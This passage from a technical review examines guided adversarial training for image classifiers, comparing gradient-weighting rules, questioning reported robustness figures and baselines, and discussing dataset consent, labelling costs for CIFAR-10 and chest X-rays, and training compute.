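For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2), this gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined gradient of (0.8, 0.4). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so both losses fall equally fast. This happens whenever both weights are positive, because the shortest vector is then perpendicular to the line joining the two gradients.

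For more than two losses, Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe method. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight to the loss that a gradient step with the current weights would reduce least. The two-gradient formula determines how much weight to shift.

If the shortest vector is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers every loss. If it is zero, training has reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step lowers every loss. Sener and Koltun point out that such a point may not be Pareto-optimal, so other parameters might still lower one loss without raising any other.

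Another weakness of MGDA is that it treats all tasks equally, even when one exists only to help another. It gives the most weight to the shortest gradient, and a task's gradient shrinks as its loss nears a minimum. If the auxiliary task is nearly solved and its gradient is (0.01, 0), while the target task's is still (0, 2), MGDA gives the auxiliary task over 99.99% of the weight. Both losses then fall at a rate of only about 0.0001, so the target task hardly improves.

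*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) explains that in practice MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods and can end at any Pareto-optimal point, with no control over which tasks do best.

Désidéri's convergence proof requires exact gradients, but neural networks train on gradients estimated from small batches. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge with estimated gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) proposes a version of MGDA with a convergence proof for this case, and *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) continues work on the problem. GAT uses the original MGDA on each batch, so the convergence guarantee that Ghamizi and colleagues cite does not cover it.

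### Other ways to combine gradients

PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes gradients only when they conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|_2^2}\, g_2$$

It does the same for g₂ and adds the results. PCGrad only changes gradients that conflict, so it would not change the pair (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the second loss would still dominate.

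*Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) generalizes PCGrad. The method sets a target for the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients and, when the actual cosine is lower, adds enough of one gradient to the other to reach the target. The target is a running average of past cosines for that pair of tasks, so it is higher for closely related tasks than for unrelated ones. With a target of zero, the method is the same as PCGrad.

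The gradient version of impartial multi-task learning (IMTL) weights tasks so that the combined gradient has an equal projection onto each task's gradient direction. Each loss then falls in proportion to the length of its own gradient.

The table shows all five rules applied to the conflicting gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Rules that normally add the gradients average them here, and Gradient Vaccine uses a target cosine of 0.5. A negative fall in the table means an increase.

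| Rule | Combined gradient | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (−0.50, 0.50) | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| PCGrad | (0.10, 0.70) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gradient Vaccine | (0.27, 0.76) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| IMTL | (0.07, 0.31) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| MGDA | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Lowering both losses at each step doesn't guarantee a better network at the end of training. For translation from English into four other languages, plain joint training averaged 22.48 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. MGDA averaged 20.37, PCGrad 22.65 and a simple version of Gradient Vaccine 22.99. For translation into English, all four were within 0.3 points of each other.

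Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses matched or beat more complex methods when training included the standard regularization techniques from single-task learning. They suggest that many of the complex methods act partly as regularizers. These comparisons measured performance without an attack, so they don't settle which rule is best for adversarial training, but they show that a rule needs to be tested against a well-tuned sum of the losses.

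### Guided adversarial training step by step

GAT turns a single-task classifier into a multi-task one for the duration of training:

1. Attach a new head for each auxiliary task to the network's second-to-last layer. A classification task gets a single layer, and a task with an answer for every pixel gets a larger decoder.
2. Draw a batch. If an auxiliary task is self-supervised, transform the pictures for it, for example by rotating them or shuffling their patches.
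3. Run ten steps of PGD on the pictures to raise the target task's loss only.
4. Calculate every task's loss on both the clean and the attacked pictures, along with a regularization term for each auxiliary task.
5. Use MGDA to choose the weights of these losses, and update the shared encoder with the weighted gradient.
6. After training, disable the auxiliary heads, which leaves an ordinary classifier.

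The attack in step 3 ignores the auxiliary tasks because only the target task has to be robust. Ghamizi and colleagues tested this choice with an auxiliary task that sorts CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles. Robust accuracy was 48.38% when the training attack targeted only the ten-class task and 36.50% when it targeted both tasks.

Step 2 differs from the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues, who classified the upright picture and used rotated copies only for the rotation loss. As published, GAT's algorithm replaces the picture with its transformed version before calculating any loss, so the network must also learn to classify rotated or shuffled pictures. This may explain why clean accuracy fell from 74.49% to 56.51% with rotation and to 43.99% with jigsaw.

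The published description is also inconsistent about the weights. The equation for GAT adds the regularization term without a weight, but the algorithm passes it to MGDA as another loss. With one auxiliary task, step 4 produces five losses, while the algorithm lists three weights and the appendix mentions four losses. Anyone reproducing GAT would have to rely on the code.

### What the curvature measure measures

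The regularization term is called the multi-task curvature bounding measure:

$$\xi(g_1,g_2) = (1-\cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|_2^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|_2^2}$$

For gradients of equal length, it simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and close to 4 if they are nearly opposite. If the lengths differ, it is also 0 for exactly opposite gradients, so a low value doesn't always mean that the tasks agree.

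Despite its name, the formula contains only first-order gradients and doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves. Yu and colleagues introduced it as part of a condition under which a PCGrad step lowers the loss at least as much as an ordinary step. The condition requires the actual curvature to be at least ξ times an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Ghamizi and colleagues chose the measure because its correlation with robust accuracy was −0.86 among adversarially trained multi-task models. A simpler measure, based only on the angle between the task gradients, had a similar correlation of −0.87. The correlation shows that networks whose task gradients agree tend to be more robust. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a flatter loss surface makes a network more robust.

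They also give a theorem that vulnerability with two tasks depends on the correlation between the tasks' gradients and on the tasks' weights. Like the theorem of Mao and colleagues, it assumes that the attacker targets both tasks, but GAT's attacker targets only one. The theorem also concerns gradients with respect to the image, whereas MGDA uses gradients with respect to the parameters.

Without the term, GAT with the animal-or-vehicle task had 44.34% robust accuracy and 83.47% clean accuracy. Adding the term raised robust accuracy by 4 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost 10.

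### CIFAR-10 results with different weighting rules

The main experiments tested ResNet-50 against PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training without an auxiliary task reached 39.09% robust accuracy. The next table shows robust accuracy with each auxiliary task and weighting rule.

| Weighting rule | Animal or vehicle | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA (GAT) | 48.38% | 36.13% | 32.95% |
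| IMTL | 48.21% | 39.93% | 33.84% |
| PCGrad | 44.74% | 41.59% | 33.80% |
| Gradient Vaccine | 35.56% | 40.17% | 36.24% |
| Equal weights, training as in Mądry and colleagues | 32.16% | 25.43% | 20.25% |
| Equal weights, training labelled "Goodfellow" | 38.24% | 34.43% | 40.50% |

With GAT, the animal-or-vehicle task raised robust accuracy by over 9 points, while the two self-supervised tasks lowered it. The animal-or-vehicle label provides no new information, because a picture's class already determines it, so any benefit must come from how the task changes training.

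MGDA beats IMTL by only 0.17 points on this task, little more than the spread of 0.11 between MGDA's repeated runs. IMTL, PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine all did better than MGDA with the other two tasks. The results therefore don't show that MGDA is the best rule in general.

MGDA's advantage over equal weights depends on the version of adversarial training. Ghamizi and colleagues report the higher equal-weight scores in their comparison of the five rules, but elsewhere they label the same scores as coming from a different version. Changing only the version moved the equal-weight scores by 6 to 20 points, about as much as changing the weighting rule.

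They also used hypervolume, the volume of possible outcomes worse than those a method achieves, to compare how well the rules balance the losses. They treat lower values as better and rank MGDA first at 0.4442, ahead of Gradient Vaccine, IMTL and PCGrad. But by their definition, a larger volume should be better, which would put MGDA last.

### Results under stronger attacks

GAT's scores under PGD-10 are not reliable evidence of robustness. The table compares them with scores under other attacks. The last two rows use a larger network and another image dataset, STL-10.

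| Test | No auxiliary task | Animal or vehicle | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 39.09% | 48.38% | 36.13% | 32.95% |
| Auto-PGD | 40.00% | 40.90% | 21.00% | 23.00% |
| FAB | 61.90% | 63.40% | 56.10% | 34.30% |
| AutoAttack | 27.01% | 32.54% | 13.82% | 29.63% |
| AutoAttack, WRN-28-10 | 36.29% | 34.44% | 25.72% | 15.99% |
| AutoAttack, STL-10 | 19.40% | 20.02% | 17.64% | 12.78% |

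With ResNet-50, the animal-or-vehicle task still raised accuracy under AutoAttack, but by 5.5 points instead of 9.3. Under Auto-PGD, the gain was less than a point. The rotation task lowered accuracy by 3 points under PGD-10 and by 13 under AutoAttack. With the larger WRN-28-10, the animal-or-vehicle task appeared to raise accuracy by 4 points under PGD, from 42.52% to 46.60%, but lowered it by almost 2 points under AutoAttack.

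These scores can't all be right. The jigsaw network did better against AutoAttack than against Auto-PGD, even though AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD. The paper also gives identical AutoAttack scores for WRN-28-10 and the much larger WRN-70-16 with every auxiliary task, which looks like a copying error.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from these tests that stronger attacks do not easily overcome GAT. But another of their experiments suggests that some of the apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. They compared an ordinary single-task network with a multi-task network trained with rotation, both without adversarial training. Attacks prepared on the single-task network fooled the multi-task one 84.55% of the time, while attacks prepared on the multi-task network fooled the single-task one only 37.95% of the time. They think the two networks have the same vulnerable regions, but gradient-based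 attacks have more trouble finding them in the multi-task network.

### The headline figure and the baselines

The abstract of the published paper gives a robust accuracy of 56.21%, measured with PGD-10 on a network with two auxiliary tasks, rotation and animal-or-vehicle. Adding rotation to the animal-or-vehicle task raised the score by almost 8 points, although rotation alone had lowered it. Jigsaw with animal-or-vehicle reached only 16.13%, and all three tasks together reached 28.24%. Ghamizi and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for the 56.21% network. Its true robust accuracy could be much lower, since the network with rotation alone lost 22 points when they switched from PGD-10 to AutoAttack.

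They also report that GAT outperforms other methods by between 3.14 and 26.4 points. The larger figure comes from comparing GAT's 48.38% with 21.98% for robust self-training on unlabelled pictures. But the published score for that method is far higher, as it is for most of the other baselines:

| Method | Score in the GAT comparison | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 21.98% | 59.53% (AutoAttack) |
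| Generated pictures from DDPM | 44.41% | 60.73% (AutoAttack) |
| TRADES | 42.76% | 53.08% (AutoAttack) |
| Rotation as a joint task | 36.50% | 50.4% (PGD) |
| Self-supervised pre-training | 27.30% | 51.05% (PGD) |

Some of the published scores come from larger networks. To compare methods with similar compute, Ghamizi and colleagues trained every method with the same network and schedule, and left out the additional techniques that Gowal and colleagues used with their generated images. That aim is reasonable, but adding half a million useful images should not leave a method 17 points below plain adversarial training, so the settings used for that method were probably unsuitable.

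The plain adversarial training that GAT was compared with was also weak. Chen, Liu and colleagues reached 47.22% with ResNet-50 and no auxiliary task, against an attack with twice as many steps. GAT with the animal-or-vehicle task reached about the same, so its gain may be mostly due to the weak baseline.

Three of the baselines seem to be mislabelled. The clean and robust scores listed for TRADES and for FAST, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, match the appendix scores for those methods combined with the animal-or-vehicle task. The scores listed for Hendrycks and colleagues match those for the animal-or-vehicle task with both tasks under attack, although their method uses a rotation task.

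Ghamizi and colleagues also combined GAT with extra data. Adding the animal-or-vehicle task raised robust self-training from 21.98% to 33.88% and CutMix from 38.95% to 41.09%. Both combinations scored below the 48.38% from the auxiliary task alone. The task can therefore improve a method that performs poorly, but these results don't show that it helps when extra data is already used well.

### Training with fewer pictures

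An auxiliary task might help most when training images are scarce. The table shows robust accuracy when training with MGDA on different fractions of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Share and attack | No auxiliary task | Animal or vehicle | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, PGD-10 | 12.46% | 13.43% | 39.20% | 32.14% |
| 25%, PGD-10 | 24.56% | 27.74% | 47.75% | 32.08% |
| 50%, PGD-10 | 33.69% | 31.94% | 16.63% | 23.79% |
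| 100%, PGD-10 | 39.09% | 48.38% | 36.13% | 32.95% |
| 10%, AutoAttack | 14.27% | 15.00% | 11.56% | 11.63% |

Rotation raised robust accuracy by 27 points when training used a tenth of the data, but halved it when training used half the data. A real benefit would be unlikely to reverse like this. Under AutoAttack, the gains from rotation and jigsaw disappeared, and the animal-or-vehicle task added less than a point. The network without an auxiliary task scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. That should not happen with the same network, so the two tests may have used different ones.

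In the abstract on the proceedings website, Ghamizi and colleagues leave out the 56.21% and report that GAT raised robust accuracy from 11% to 42% with limited data. This matches a test with the animal-or-vehicle task and only four steps of PGD. With ten steps, robust accuracy rose from 8.37% to 22.42%. The network trained with the auxiliary task was therefore not very robust, since six more attack steps cut its score almost in half. The data was also less limited than the abstract suggests, because each network first trained normally on all 50,000 pictures and used only a tenth of them for adversarial training.

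### Chest X-rays

Auxiliary tasks suit medical images because hospitals have few scans of some diseases but often record other facts about the patient. Ghamizi and colleagues tested GAT on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays from one hospital. The target task was to detect atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), edema (fluid in the lungs) or pneumonia. Auxiliary tasks included predicting the patient's age or gender, or detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or pneumothorax (air around the lung).

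They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives 50%. Each cell in the table shows AUC under attack, followed by AUC on unaltered X-rays, both as percentages. The attack was PGD-10 with a budget of 4/255.

| Auxiliary task | Atelectasis | Edema | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
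| None | 50.00 / 58.76 | 55.69 / 52.42 | 38.70 / 56.66 |
| Cardiomegaly | 71.20 / 71.97 | 52.74 / 55.79 | 57.47 / 57.05 |
| Pneumothorax | 70.93 / 71.92 | 47.40 / 58.86 | 32.25 / 56.74 |
| Age | 46.26 / 66.89 | 59.17 / 53.41 | 49.15 / 56.58 |
| Gender | 83.00 / 83.35 | 31.46 / 56.07 | 60.08 / 57.59 |
| Jigsaw | 63.81 / 65.92 | 70.47 / 67.77 | 46.45 / 56.47 |
| Rotation | 78.32 / 74.50 | 52.59 / 55.98 | 60.76 / 60.00 |

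Predicting gender raised the robust AUC for atelectasis by 33 points but lowered it for edema by 24. Jigsaw was the only auxiliary task that improved robust AUC for all three diseases. Without an auxiliary task, the networks were barely better than guessing even on unaltered X-rays, so the largest gains are measured against networks that had learned almost nothing. The results include no repeated runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

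The attack was probably too weak to measure robustness. A successful attack lowers the scores of X-rays that show the disease and raises the scores of those that don't, and neither change can increase AUC. Yet robust AUC is higher than clean AUC in 7 of the 21 cases, and for atelectasis with gender it is only 0.35 points lower. Reporting errors could also explain some of these results. AutoAttack could help settle the question, but the paper's AutoAttack results cover only CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

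Results were similar on ROBIN, a set of photographs related to ImageNet. Adding the task of predicting edge directions raised robust accuracy from 56.78% to 94.93%, just below the clean accuracy of 98.59%.

### Balancing clean and adversarial losses

Xue and colleagues later applied gradient adjustment to adversarial training without auxiliary tasks. Their method sets a target, such as 0.8, for the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients. If the similarity is at or below the target, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach the target, using the same formula as Gradient Vaccine. If the similarity is above the target, the method uses only the clean gradient.

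They compared this with a fixed sum that weights the two losses equally. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.39% with the fixed sum to 86.59%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 47.03% to 74.42% under PGD and from 39.96% to 63.01% under Auto-PGD, but only from 65.38% to 68.61% under a targeted version of FAB.

The PGD result is hard to believe because it would put a small network trained only on CIFAR-10 level with the leaderboard's best model, which used 300 million generated images and was tested against a stronger attack. When Xue and colleagues raised the attack budget to 32/255, four times the usual size, accuracy was still 70.33% under PGD but fell to 44.55% under Auto-PGD. Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows is a common sign of gradient masking, though the published scores alone can't confirm it. On CIFAR-100, where the tests included AutoAttack, the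 improvement over a fixed sum was smaller.

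## What it costs to collect and label the data

To use extra training data, researchers have to obtain the pictures, check that they fit the task, label them, and secure the legal and ethical right to use them. On CIFAR-10, the first three steps took researchers very little effort, because search engines had supplied the pictures and classifiers did the checking and labelling. But nobody had asked the people in the pictures for permission, and the collection the pictures came from is no longer available. Auxiliary tasks don't require collecting more pictures, but some need expert labels or patients' personal details.

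### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The 500,000 pictures that Carmon and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its makers withdrew in 2020. Antonio Torralba and William Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University had built it by automatically searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns and storing the resulting pictures under each noun. The nouns came from WordNet, a database of English words that includes insults, and some of those insults stayed on the list.

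Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found that 80 Million Tiny Images used racist slurs as categories. One slur had nearly 2,000 pictures, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and the dataset also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. Its creators had reported that 23% of the pictures, or about 18 million, had people in them. Prabhu and Birhane reported that none of the dataset's pictures were obtained with consent.

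After press coverage of the audit, the makers apologized in a statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduced. They blamed the automatic use of WordNet nouns and said they could not clean the collection by hand because it was too large and the pictures were often too small for people to recognize what they showed. At two seconds per picture, inspecting all 79.3 million once would take about 44,000 hours, or 22 years of full-time work. They withdrew the collection permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, as Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* reported.

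*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that even a few harmful images can cancel the advantage of a very large data set. The images therefore need checking, and that work grows with the size of the data set, even if the images themselves are free.

### What the withdrawal meant for later work

The offensive labels probably had little effect on the robust classifiers, because Carmon and colleagues replaced the search keywords with pseudo-labels for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Relabeling does not resolve the lack of consent, which concerns the pictures themselves. Some of the selected pictures probably show people, such as riders on horses.

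Researchers who honour the makers' request to stop using Tiny Images can no longer repeat the selection, improve it or search the collection for other classes. It is less clear whether the request covers smaller sets taken from the collection. Carmon and colleagues had already published their 500,000 pictures, and Rebuffi and colleagues still trained on half a million Tiny Images in 2021. CIFAR-10, which remains the standard test, is also a labelled subset of the collection.

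Generated images remove the need for the larger collection, and they have since given higher robust accuracy than the web images did. But the generators for CIFAR-10 were trained on its 50,000 training images, so this approach still depends on a small part of Tiny Images.

Other sources have the same problem with consent. Prabhu and Birhane list six groups of large image collections and give the number of consensual pictures in each as zero. The list includes ImageNet and Places, which supplied added data for BiaMAT. They also argue that a Creative Commons licence does not solve the problem, because it covers copyright, not the consent of the person photographed. Using reverse image search, they easily identified people in revealing ImageNet photographs, including teachers and doctors, which shows the risk to those photographed.

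### Finding pictures that fit the task

A large collection may contain few useful pictures. Carmon and colleagues kept one in every 159 Tiny Images, and they judged that they could add few more while keeping the ten classes about equal in size. Adding more would have meant accepting pictures that fitted the classes less well. The ten classes are common animals and vehicles, so the share of useful pictures would probably be even lower for an unusual object.

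Search keywords were not enough to select the pictures, because only about 590,000 pictures had a keyword that also occurred in CIFAR-10, and many of those did not show the object named. The selection classifier could search all the pictures, but it had to be trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 human labels. Checking the pictures therefore took little extra work only because people had already labelled a set of the same kind.

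The added pictures must also exclude copies of the test pictures, which would make the test score too high. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within an l2 distance of about 7.8 from any test picture, with colour values running from 0 to 1. This removed 13.5 million pictures, or 17% of the collection. That is about 1,350 for each of the 10,000 test pictures, so most were probably not copies. Plain pictures with little contrast can be close to many others by this measure. Discarding them by mistake did little harm because tens of millions remained, but such a wide margin would remove too much of a small medical collection.

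### Where the labels come from

Nearly all the labels in Taskonomy and CheXpert, the two data sets behind most of the auxiliary-task experiments, were made without paying people to examine each picture.

Taskonomy uses 3D scans of building interiors. Software calculated depth, surface normals and curvature from the scans and detected edges in the images. The segmentation labels came from a network trained on another data set, so they are in effect pseudo-labels. The segmentation scores in the Taskonomy experiments therefore measure agreement with that network, including any mistakes it made. Once a building has been scanned, adding another geometric task requires only computation, but someone without scans would have to buy equipment and visit each building.

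CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. If a radiologist spent a minute on each X-ray, labelling them all for one diagnosis would take about 3,700 hours. Most of the labels instead come from software that searched the reports radiologists had already written while treating the patients. For each of 14 findings, the software recorded whether a report described it as present, absent or uncertain, and left the label blank if the report did not mention it. Radiologists labelled only the small validation and test sets.

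Using software to extract labels from radiologists' reports is cheap, but it leaves some labels missing. Ghamizi and colleagues count 35,544 X-rays in CheXpert with a definite label for edema and only 17,615 with one for pneumonia. An X-ray without a label for an auxiliary task cannot contribute to that task's loss. The software can also misread a report, and a radiologist may leave out a finding that did not matter for the patient's treatment.

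Ghamizi and colleagues divide auxiliary tasks into self-supervised tasks and tasks that use additional labels from human experts. But their main CIFAR-10 and CheXpert experiments needed no new labels. They derived the animal-or-vehicle label from the ten existing classes, took age and gender from patient data, and used diagnoses that CheXpert already included. The experiments therefore show what auxiliary tasks cost when the labels already exist, which can be much less than when starting from unlabelled images.

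| Auxiliary task | Source of the label | New human work | Personal data needed for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or jigsaw | The picture itself | None | None |
| Animal or vehicle | Existing class labels | One decision for each of ten classes | None |
| Depth or surface normals | 3D scans | Scanning each building | Possibly, if the building is a private home |
| Age or gender | Patient records | Linking records to X-rays | Yes |
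| Diagnosis in a written report | Software that reads reports | Writing and testing the software | Yes |
| Diagnosis not in any report | A medical specialist | Examining every X-ray | Often, if the specialist needs the patient's history |

The rotation, jigsaw and animal-or-vehicle tasks take almost no work to label. Age and gender labels also take little work for a hospital that already has the records, but using them means linking X-rays to personal details that could help someone who obtains the data identify a patient. The finished classifier needs only the X-ray, because GAT disables the auxiliary heads after training. However, the shared encoder retains what it learned about recognizing age or gender. A hospital that wants to publish the classifier would have to consider whether the encoder's features reveal more than the diagnosis.

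### A labelling budget

Pseudo-labels save most of the labour when people can label the pictures easily. Suppose a team has 500,000 unlabelled pictures that all fit its ten classes, and wants to train a robust classifier. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- Three people label each picture, and the majority decides.
- Each judgement takes five seconds.
- An hour of work costs $20, including fees and supervision.
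- People also label 10,000 separate test pictures under every plan, because pseudo-labels would not give a reliable test score.
- The budget excludes computation and the cost of obtaining the pictures.

Labelling one picture costs about 8 cents at the assumed pace and hourly cost. Both assumptions are illustrative, not market quotes, and changing either would change all three totals by the same factor.

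| Plan | Pictures labelled by people | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all 500,000 | 510,000 | 2,125 | $42,500 |
| Label 50,000 and pseudo-label the rest | 60,000 | 250 | $5,000 |
| Label 8,000 and pseudo-label the rest | 18,000 | 75 | $1,500 |

The $5,000 plan is closest to the main experiment by Carmon and colleagues, which used 50,000 labelled and 500,000 pseudo-labelled pictures. Labelling everything would cost $37,500 more. On SVHN, using true labels instead of pseudo-labels for the extra pictures added less than half a point of robust accuracy, so the additional money would probably improve robustness very little on a similar task. It might help more where many pseudo-labels are wrong, or where people could also remove pictures that do not fit.

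The $1,500 plan is riskier. Self-training with 8,000 labels gave lower robust accuracy than with all 50,000, even though the classifier that selected the pictures was trained on all 50,000. A team that has to find its own relevant pictures would therefore need more than 8,000 labels or have to accept a less suitable set. Carmon and colleagues expected a slightly weaker selection classifier to make little difference, but they did not test this.

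Using expert labels raises the cost of all three plans much more than it changes the ratios between them. If a specialist costs $150 an hour and takes one minute per label, labelling a picture three times costs $7.50. The three plans then cost about $3.8 million, $450,000 and $135,000. Pseudo-labels save far more money here, but they may not work as well, because medical images are harder to label and the diseases of interest can be rare.

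Labelling can be cheap because the labellers are underpaid. Prabhu and Birhane point out that this happens on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which large image collections often rely on. They also cite flaws in ImageNet's labels. Each picture gets only one label, even if it shows several objects, and labellers had too narrow a choice. Projects that pay for faster labelling may also have to pay for corrections later.

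### Medical images and rare conditions

Medical researchers cannot collect another half a million suitable X-rays from the web. Taking X-rays that patients don't need, just to enlarge a training set, would expose people to radiation and be hard to justify. Existing X-rays are spread across hospitals, and each hospital has to agree to share them and protect its patients' identities. Scanners and patients also differ between hospitals, so added X-rays may not fit the original task.

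Consent rules are also stricter for medical images than for pictures from the web. Prabhu and Birhane trace the principle of informed consent to the 1947 Nuremberg Code and the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, which shaped how medical researchers collect data, including photographs. United States rules also allow the less strict "broad consent". Prabhu and Birhane want review boards to oversee large image collections in general, which would bring some of the costs of medical research to other fields.

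Rare conditions make the shortage worse, because even a large collection may contain few X-rays that show the disease. Ghamizi and colleagues also used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their table of labels lists only 82 positive examples of edema and 30,723 negative ones. These add up to the number of patients, so the table apparently counts one X-ray per patient. At that rate, a researcher would need X-rays from about 376,000 patients to find 1,000 positive examples, which is almost six times the number of patients in CheXpert.

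So few cases also make testing unreliable. If a researcher sets aside a fifth of the patients for testing, about 16 of them will have edema. For a classifier with an AUC of 75%, the measured AUC would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A new method could seem several points better just because of which 16 patients were in the test set.

Pseudo-labels cannot easily supply the missing cases either. A labeller that detects 90% of edema cases and wrongly reports edema in 1% of other patients would be about 99% accurate overall. But in another group like the NIH one, it would find 74 real cases and 307 false ones, so four fifths of its positive labels would be wrong. CIFAR-10 does not have this problem because its ten classes are equally common. Generated X-rays would not solve the problem either, because a generator trained on the same collection would have at most 82 examples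 of edema to learn from.

The same disease can be rare in one collection and common in another. Ghamizi and colleagues describe edema as very scarce in both of their collections, but their table lists 14,929 positive examples in CheXpert, or 42% of the X-rays with a definite label. The NIH table has a positive or negative label for every patient and every finding, so it probably counts a finding as absent when the report does not mention it, whereas the CheXpert counts leave such cases out. GAT's main results for edema come from CheXpert, so they do not show how the method would perform with only 82 cases, as in the NIH collection. Ghamizi and colleagues also tested GAT on that collection and report that this confirmed their results, but with so few cases any score for edema would be very uncertain.

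An auxiliary task can use labels that are available for far more patients. In the NIH collection, 43.5% of patients are female, so a gender task would give the encoder thousands of examples of each gender. This might help the encoder learn useful features, but the output head for edema would still have only 82 positive examples, and fewer once some are set aside for testing.

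## What the computation costs

Once a team has its pictures and labels, most of the remaining expense is computation. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eight or nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding pictures doesn't increase the computation per training step, but most of the benefit of a very large set comes from training for longer. Auxiliary tasks don't require collecting more pictures, but some add computation to every step.

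### Counting passes through the network

Training a network on an image takes a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. PGD with K steps adds K more pairs of passes before each weight update, for a total of K + 1. By this simple count, PGD-10 training takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

That is a little too high, because an attack needs the gradient for the picture but not for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues count in units of one forward pass. An ordinary backward pass costs about two units, so an ordinary training step costs three. In an attack step the backward pass costs only one unit, so the whole step costs two. This gives

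$$\text{plain adversarial training: } 2K+3 \qquad\qquad \text{TRADES: } 2K+7$$

TRADES takes four more units of computation because it also runs the clean picture through the network twice, once for the attack and once for the loss, and sends gradients back through two outputs instead of one. The table shows each count divided by three to compare it with ordinary training.

| Attack steps K | Simple count | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
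|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The total also depends on the cost of one forward pass. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give 10.5 billion arithmetic operations for WRN-28-10 on one CIFAR-10 picture, or about 290 for each of its 36 million weights. The number is so high because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the picture. Multiplying 290 by the 27 units of a TRADES step gives almost exactly the rule that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own training runs:

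$$\text{operations} \approx 7{,}822\,N D$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of times the network trains on a picture, counting repeats. The usual estimate of training computation for language models is 6ND, because they use each weight once per token and train without an attack. Doubling a picture's width and height gives a convolutional network four times as many positions at which to apply its weights, so running the same network takes about four times as much computation.

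The next table gives operation counts for four networks, calculated from the rule. The size of the last network is an estimate based on similar networks.

| Network | Weights | Pictures processed | Operations | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million EDM pictures | 36 million | 20 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million EDM pictures | 36 million | 120 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% |
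| WRN-70-16, 50 million EDM pictures | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16, 300 million generated pictures | about 365 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |

Each network took six or seven times as much computation as the one above it and gained three to four points. The last one only sorts tiny images into ten classes, but training it took about 1/28 as much computation as training Llama 7B, a language model trained on a trillion tokens.

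### Why added pictures call for longer training

The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. Robust self-training took more compute, but only because Carmon and colleagues doubled the batch size. Their network trained on about 10 million images, counting repeats, compared with 5 million for the usual 100 passes over CIFAR-10.

Added pictures change how much a network gains from further training. Altstidl and colleagues trained a medium-sized LOT network for 200, 400 and 600 passes. Without generated pictures, its certified accuracy stayed between 63.4% and 63.9%, so the extra training had little effect. With five million generated pictures, it rose from 66.95% at 200 passes to 68.17% at 400 and 68.66% at 600. A team that wants the full benefit of its added pictures therefore has to train for longer.

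### Generating and filtering pictures

Debenedetti and colleagues left the computation used to generate images out of their totals. They called it negligible compared with training and pointed out that many training runs can share the same images. Whether it is negligible depends on how often the network uses each image.

A diffusion model runs its network once or twice for each denoising step, depending on the sampling method, so a picture made in 20 steps takes 20 to 40 forward passes. Training on it once with TRADES and PGD-10 takes 27. If a forward pass of the diffusion model takes as much compute as one of WRN-28-10, making a picture takes about as much compute as training on it once. The table shows this calculation for four cases, under the same assumption and excluding the compute used to train the generator.

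| Pictures and network | Cost of generation, relative to training the classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 million, WRN-28-10, 400 passes | 4 to 7% |
| The same, but keeping the best fifth of 5 million | 19 to 38% |
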